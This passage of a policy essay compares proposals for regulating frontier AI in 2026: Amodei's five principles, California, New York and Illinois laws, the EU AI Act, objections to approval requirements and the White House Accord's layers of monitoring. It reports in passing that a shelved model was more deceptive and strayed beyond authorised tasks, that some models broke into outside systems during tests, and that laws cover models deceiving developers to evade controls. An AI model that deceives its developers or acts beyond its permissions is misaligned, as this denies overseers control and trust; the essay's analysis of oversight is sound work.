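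1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training the model or using it internally, as well as at release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations that the government licenses, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
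3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model could not help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them.

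Amodei suggests that the auditors also stage simulated cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its weights from theft, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. This matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the conditions a regulator has attached to it.

Unlike the others, the fourth principle, a waiting period, applies without anyone having to find that a model is dangerous. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It gives people time to study a new model before that model helps to build another. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. But progress could still be very fast if each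 round brought a large gain, which the wait does not limit. The wait also ends unless the agency acts, so the state must show that more time is needed.

AI already does enough of this work for the limit to matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

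Amodei does not want the new law to replace other protections. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei thinks federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A company that complied could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care.

### His commercial interest, and the critics who want more

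Amodei runs one of the companies that his law would regulate. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before his essay appeared, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day he published the essay, WPXI reports. The rise may have had other causes, but investors were evidently not alarmed by his proposal. The law would bind Anthropic's American rivals too, and asking for it would make the company look more responsible. Anthropic has delayed training its next model, which a company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to do.

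Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essay. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, according to Common Dreams. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei now promises to make his five principles one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will still oppose strong legislation. To test this, he suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and publicly ask Anthropic whether it supports it.

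Bullock questions whether Anthropic means what its chief executive writes. Other critics think the plan would be too weak even if all of it became law. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, says the waiting periods would still let the industry get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement. Sanders and Casar responded by again calling for a ban.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but argues that requiring companies to test their models would change little unless bad results had consequences, since the major companies already run tests and use outside testers. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has two safety frameworks, one that it wrote to comply with California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Embedded evaluators could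 help expose this, but he says companies have not yet given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The deepest objection applies to any scheme in which a company must persuade examiners that its model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of doing great damage is safe. If so, strict examiners would in effect ban such models. Westover instead expects companies to carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval", because examiners would have to rely on confusing and disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue.

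A developer's own tests can sometimes stop a release, as OpenAI's did when they found enough wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. But finding faults in some models does not prove that the others are safe.

Westover prefers rules that do not require judging each model. One would make companies wait six months before using a new model for AI research and development. Another would cap the computing power they use for such research. These rules are much easier to apply, since an inspector only has to check a date or a quantity. But they lack the main attraction of approval, because companies would have to wait as long to use a safe and useful model as a dangerous one.

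### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Moment of control | Who examines | What must be shown | What happens on failure | Whether benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | Training, testing, release and later use | A new regulator, using independent evaluators and evidence from AISI | That the developer's safety claims hold up | The regulator can pause, delay, prohibit or suspend | Possibly, when ministers decide which risks to accept |
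| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Approval in advance for high-risk systems, with duties at every stage | Presumably the single oversight body | Presumably that the risk to human rights is acceptable | No approval, and sanctions for wrongdoing | As a reason to keep the rules proportionate |
| U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 | Release, though the duty to take part may begin at training | Department of Energy | Only that the developer is taking part and supplying what officials request | Those who do not take part cannot release and pay fines; bad test results have no set consequence | No |
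| Amodei | Training, internal use, release and work on a successor | Government agencies or licensed private testers, plus embedded evaluators | That safety and security have kept up with capability | Regulators can block the model or extend the wait | Only as a reason not to pause all development |

All four proposals would have officials examine only a system's risks and leave its benefits to the market, so they would enforce only the part of the March 2023 sentence about manageable risks. This is odd, because the case for approval starts from the claim that systems differ in their benefits as well as their risks. A model that might help cure a disease would face the same safety test as one that writes advertisements.

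Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it. If Amodei is right, developers can usually reduce the risks and still get the benefits, so nobody has to trade large benefits against large risks. If some serious risks prove hard to reduce, an examiner will have to decide whether a system's benefits justify them, and none of these proposals offers guidance on how to do that.

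### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Large companies can often survive rules that would ruin small ones. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that a company with billions of dollars can absorb the cost of expensive independent testing much more easily. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, fears that companies with many lawyers will write the rules and then, in Freedom Bunker's words, "close the club behind them". Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is one of the largest, told AI companies in September to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel.

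The usual reply is to regulate only the largest developers. Amodei's law would exempt smaller firms, and OpenAI has also argued for focusing rules on the biggest companies. This protects most start-ups, which build products on models trained by other companies. But S. 2938 applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the compute threshold, so a ten-person firm that adapted a very large open-weight model could have the same duties as the company that trained it. The bill sets no fee for the government's tests, which would help such a firm, but the minimum fine of $1 million a day is the same for everyone.

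An exemption for small firms does less for a company that is trying to join the leaders, because the company will face approval for the first time just as it starts to compete with them. The cost of testing is unlikely to stop it, since a company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford the tests. Delay or favouritism could hurt it more. Westover warns that where safety judgements have no settled method, regulators might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a single licensing body would concentrate too much power and face political pressure from both the industry and its opponents.

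Amodei's waiting period could protect the leader or help its rivals. If "much more capable" means more capable than the best model anywhere, only the leading company has to wait, and the others can catch up. If it means more capable than the company's own previous model, every company has to wait, and the leader keeps its place. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could change who is ahead.

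Requiring approval would probably reduce competition most by restricting open-weight models. These models give small firms an alternative to buying access from the leading companies, and Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese ones can be up to 30 times cheaper. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator would have good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before allowing publication. Companies that keep their weights private would benefit from that caution, even if the regulator didn't intend to favour them.

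## The case for making developers set and publish their own limits

An examiner needs a standard to apply, and some people think nobody can write a good one yet. They want the law to require each developer to set and publish its own limits, keep to them and report what goes wrong, so that legislators can use the evidence to write stricter rules later. California's SB 53 has worked this way since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will add compulsory audits in 2028.

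The claim that standards aren't ready has good support. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on each stage of managing AI risk, from planning to mitigation. It found no stable scientific consensus, because the technology changes so quickly, and found that most existing AI standards were designed for narrower systems. Even listing the ways people might misuse a model is difficult, since its abilities depend on how they prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A threshold written into a statute today could soon be wrong, and legislatures are slow to amend statutes.

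Developers also know far more about their own models than officials do. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend "evidence-generating policy", laws designed partly to produce the information that later laws will need. California's legislature cited their principles in SB 53. It found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation.

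### What the state laws require

The three laws share most of their wording. Each requires large developers to write and publish a frontier AI framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

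The developer must explain in its framework which capability thresholds it uses, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the risks of using its models internally. The laws set no thresholds of their own, so a developer could set thresholds so high that none of its models would reach them. But it must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty if it does not.

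A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for a new model, but it can wait until the model's release to do so, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand. State officials receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but they have no power to restrict that use.

These duties apply in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The sponsors of New York's bill had wanted to base the threshold on computing spending instead, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), because a start-up can build an advanced model with investors' money long before it earns much.

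The main differences between the laws are in how quickly companies must report incidents and who checks their work.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
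| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |

New York law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement only has to give the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a developer can meet these conditions no matter how dangerous its model is.

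The Illinois audit is a more serious check. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explains any deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

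The company chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor's independence matters. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and banned payments that depended on the audit's result. But the auditor checks compliance, so a company that follows a weak framework can still pass.

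### Whether the laws will produce useful evidence

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report yearly on the incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must advise whether to update the law's main definitions. New York's regulator will start reporting in 2028 and must include any changes to the law it recommends. These duties fit the plan of learning first and tightening the rules later, though the figures will be anonymous totals and the individual reports are exempt from public-records laws.

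The bigger problem is how narrowly the laws define an incident. In California and New York, developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only this last category covers near misses. An amendment listed in a California State Assembly committee analysis narrowed SB 53 by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

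Anyone hoping to write good rules before a disaster needs to learn from near misses, but the laws now require companies to report few of them. The breach at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably had to report it to California only if the models had deceived the company to evade its controls. New York's original bill would have covered any autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That description fits the breach much better.

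### The EU's version

The EU's AI Act combines self-set limits with a regulator that can act against a model. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to test those models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this class. It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

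The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lets companies decide which risks are acceptable. A developer that signs its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a framework that sets out in advance how the developer will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The framework must include measurable tiers of risk and allow a safety margin. Every signatory must consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the company should not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

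The Code therefore comes closer than the American laws to setting a condition on building a model, although the developer writes the condition. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused in 2025. Developers that have not signed must still meet the Act's duties and find another way to show that they do.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. The office can demand documents and access to a model for evaluation, and it can require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. The office has no express power to stop a training run, so an American company that lost access to the European market could keep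 developing the model at home.

### The clause that California and New York dropped

Both states' legislatures first passed bills with a limit that developers could not set for themselves. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people would use them in high-risk settings. That month he requested the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues later wrote. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such prohibition.

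New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate clause required appropriate safeguards against that risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating it, so using a model to build its successor would probably have counted as deployment. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation.

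Governor Kathy Hochul signed this bill in December 2025 with both clauses intact, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten version, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the entire original article with one that contains neither clause. "Deploy" now means only making a model available to others. Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that it removes the prohibition.

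Hochul never publicly explained why this clause had to be removed. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That complaint could apply to a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but she did not single out that phrase.

The clause was most likely dropped because California's law did not have one. Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the entire bill's text with California's. The sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, restored the 72-hour deadline and got a new oversight office, but failed to restore the ban on unsafe models.

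Industry pressure probably contributed. Lobbyists argued that state laws should be uniform so that companies would know which rules they faced, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement against Bores the week Hochul's proposal became public. Her spokesperson said donations do not affect government decisions. It is harder to know what happened in California, where legislative officials refused to release records that might identify who requested the late changes to SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

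The change matters most when a company's own tests go badly. Suppose they show that a new model gives expert help with biological weapons and that the available safeguards don't work. Under the original New York bill, the company could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable, regardless of its own policy. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes this ban as a way of forcing companies to follow their policies. Under the new law, whether the company can release the model depends on its framework. Release is a violation if the company has promised to hold back such a model, but if it has promised only to consider doing so, it can publish the test results and release the model the same day.

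### How self-set limits have worked

Companies were promising to set and publish their own limits before any law required it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. The researchers, from the AI risk management group SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, quoting the relevant text and explaining their reasoning.

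Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most companies said they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured their risks against their competitors', which could lower standards across the industry. Some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation.

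Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a reckless company with a thorough document would outscore a cautious one with a thin document. They also compared a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their methods. But inexperience doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best practice already in any company's framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

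Companies have sometimes delayed or shelved models despite close competition. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. The model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Two months later, Amodei revealed that Anthropic was delaying its next training run by at least six weeks, a long time when competitors are so close.

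These cases are weak evidence of how often companies hold back, because outsiders rarely hear about the models that narrowly passed. Both companies also remained free to change their minds. A company in a weaker financial position, or one that had just lost its lead, might have decided differently.

### Whether a company can judge its own case

One objection is that a developer assessing its own model loses money if the model fails the assessment. Few people would let a drug company with a similar financial stake approve its own medicines.

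Supporters reply that a published limit is a promise that others can enforce. An attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about it. Employees who work on these risks can report a violation, with legal protection in California and Illinois. A promise can also be easier to enforce than a general ban on unreasonable risk, because a court would only have to decide what the company promised and what it did. Under a general ban, the court would have to judge how dangerous the model was, which scientists dispute.

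This reply works well for precise promises, but the laws give companies a reason to avoid making them. A company can be caught breaking a promise to stop training at a specific test score, but probably not a promise to respond appropriately. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic has a separate framework for California, which suggests that companies may already be keeping their legal promises separate from their working policies.

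Companies can also change a promise that becomes inconvenient. They have 30 days after making a material change to publish it and their reasons for it. As the laws are worded, a company could loosen its framework, release a model that the old version would have prohibited, and disclose the change a few weeks later. It would risk legal action for misleading the public if the old version was still on its website, but the laws do not require it to publish the change before releasing the model.

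Regulators could make these promises more precise without setting the limits themselves. The EU's Code already calls for measurable tiers. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California asks only how they approach it. New York's new office also has broad authority to write rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office might use that authority to require limits that an outsider could check. It would find it much harder to restore the bar on unsafe models, because the legislature removed that bar.

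## The case against a legal precondition

Some people think companies should be free to build and release AI models without first meeting a legal condition, though they agree on little else. President Trump calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). The British government takes the danger seriously but doubts that a national law would reduce it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to bring much the same kinds of risk as earlier technologies. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that societies should get better at withstanding harm instead of restricting development.

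Opponents of a legal precondition point to the harm from delay, competition between countries, the difficulty of judging a general-purpose model before anyone has used it, and the incentives that approval creates for officials and large companies. Some of these objections apply to any precondition, but many apply only to a slow or clumsy one.

### Two governments that have refused

In the spring of 2026 some American officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. In late May the White House cancelled the signing of a draft order after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" on America's lead over China, even though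 the draft had ruled out compulsory approval.

The president signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. The order lets developers volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

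Trump's later statements are harder to interpret. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. But Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports the word as "globalist", not "robust". Opposition to "robust" regulation would cover an American statute, while opposition to "globalist" regulation might cover only international rules.

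The Trump administration has also fought laws much milder than a precondition. In February it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Yet it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted of having stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things (The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026)). The administration seems to object to fixed legal rules more than to government control.

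In Britain, the Labour Party's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The Labour government has not introduced such a bill. It rejected Sobel's ban as not the "right approach", but left room for narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. What he told companies is close to the open letter's condition, but it is a request. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that the announcement contained "no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises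 greater safeguards*).

### Lives and growth lost to delay

In posts reproduced in RedState's *Trump* (2026), Trump predicts that AI and data centres will be "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and complains that Google wants to build a plant in Finland because American permits are too difficult. Narayan made a similar point to MPs in July, saying that faster permits and planning had supported more than £28 billion of private investment in Britain's AI growth zones (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Both men were talking about permits for buildings, but medicines are a closer parallel, and economists have studied preconditions in that field for fifty years.

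From 1938, American companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. In 1962 Congress also required evidence that the drug worked, and made companies wait for explicit approval.

Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), used data from before the change to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. His model predicted about 41 a year for the rest of the decade, but companies introduced only about 16. He found little evidence that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

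Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Regulation probably explains part of the American fall, but other causes clearly contributed.

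Estimates of the lives lost to American delays in approving drugs are shakier. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who documented how much earlier many drugs reached British patients, calculated in the 1970s that one heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew the tablets from general use in 1975 after they damaged patients' eyes and, in some cases, the lining of the abdomen. But related drugs were later shown to save lives after heart attacks, so people probably did die because of the American delay.

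Approval also kept harmful and useless products off the market. When the FDA reviewed drugs that went on sale between 1938 and 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the 1938 law to hold up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more safety data. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Her refusal to approve it is good evidence for having some precondition, but it can't show that the benefits of the stricter 1962 precondition outweighed its drawbacks.

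Lawmakers can learn more from what happened after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. Companies still needed approval throughout this period, but they got it sooner because the FDA had more reviewers.

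Nuclear power is a less clear case. The stakes are high. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that reactors had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of building American reactors more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and he blamed much of the rise on tightening safety rules. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules only partly explained the higher cost of containment buildings.

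Other countries also license reactors, and reactor costs did not rise in the same way in all of them. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found that South Korea's had become cheaper. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected that this comparison left out interest during construction, which accounts for much of the cost of a delay. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, licensing two new reactors took about four years, and the company then needed another twelve to get both running.

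It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, but people waiting for a new model can keep using the old one, so they lose only the difference between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect organisations to take decades to reshape their work around AI, which suggests that this loss would be small. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs that firms' use of AI is "often quite widespread but quite shallow". Companies that have barely used the current models would probably lose little by waiting a few months for the next. Waiting several years would be much worse, particularly if better models speed up medical research. The harm from delay is therefore a strong objection to slow approval but a fairly weak one to a quick check.

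### Losing the lead

A more general objection is competition. Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. If he is right, even a fast and accurate check could be a mistake, because it would hold back only the companies that obey American law. But not every check would necessarily delay them long enough to lose a lead. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, shares Trump's worry about China and still wants "some guardrails".

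Britain has no comparable lead to lose. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes the government's argument that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". This is a good objection to a national law meant to stop superintelligence from ever existing, but a weaker one to a condition on release, which could keep an unsafe product out of British hospitals even if people abroad kept using it.

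Neither version is an argument against a precondition that the leading countries adopt together. Trump opposes that too. He told the United Nations in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI" (Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*).

### Governing uses instead of models

A drug company tests a medicine for a particular disease, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a fraudster or a salesperson. Email providers and web browsers are better placed to stop the fraud because they can inspect the link in the email.

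Narayanan and Kapoor call their general approach resilience. They contrast it with nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, including through licensing. They think such attempts will fail as models become cheaper to build, and will meanwhile leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose safeguards might all fail in the same way. They argue that stronger defences would help whether or not AI turns out to be catastrophic, whereas drastic restrictions would do a lot of damage if it doesn't. They do favour laws that require transparency and incident reporting and protect whistleblowers, which puts them closer to California's legislature than to the White House.

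British ministers also prefer to regulate AI "at the point of use". Narayan gave this answer in January when someone asked how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought could seriously help people make weapons of mass destruction (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He mentioned procurement law, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector, and existing protections against chemical and biological incidents. Neither would stop a company from releasing the model to everyone else. But the government is spending on resilience, with another £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street.

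The main problem with relying on laws that govern use is that a model can do harm before it has any users, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did when they broke into outside systems during tests. Trump's June order tells prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers, but they would find it very hard to convict an engineer whose test accidentally caused a break-in.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these were ordinary engineering failures with ordinary remedies, such as better isolation of test systems. They may well be right, but a law requiring proper isolation before a test begins would be a precondition on development, and an inspector could check compliance without predicting how people will use the model. Their argument counts against a licence that depends on such predictions, but not against conditions on how developers test models or guard the weights.

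Building resilience also takes time, and holding back a release is one way to get it. The June order lets the government and developers choose partners to receive a model early, so that those partners can strengthen critical infrastructure before others have the model, but only if the developer volunteers.

### Cautious officials and protected incumbents

Milton and Rose Friedman set out the classic complaint about requiring official approval in *Free to Choose* (1980). An official who approves a drug that kills people will be publicly blamed, while one who rejects a drug that would have saved lives will probably never hear about it, because the people who die don't know the drug could have saved them. Even a conscientious official will therefore reject too many drugs.

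The FDA's later history suggests that legislators can correct for this. By the 2000s, with fees and deadlines in place, it was reviewing new drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts, as Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012). An AI regulator might also face pressure to approve models. Three well-connected men helped to stop a voluntary scheme in one night in May, so an official who refused a leading company's model could expect a lot of blame.

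Many opponents also fear that approval would entrench the largest companies. Trump evidently doesn't share this fear, since he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Informal oversight can also favour large companies. In August 2026 the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading firms to discuss how it would handle frontier models. It kept the resulting rulebook private, and smaller labs were unhappy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A statute would be public, so smaller labs could at least read the rules. The complaint about entrenchment is mostly an objection to bad design, because deadlines, adequate staff and published criteria would answer much of it.

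### What the White House Accord asks of companies

The administration's main alternative to a statute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general.) The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text, which describes four layers of control:

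1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company deals with what they find.

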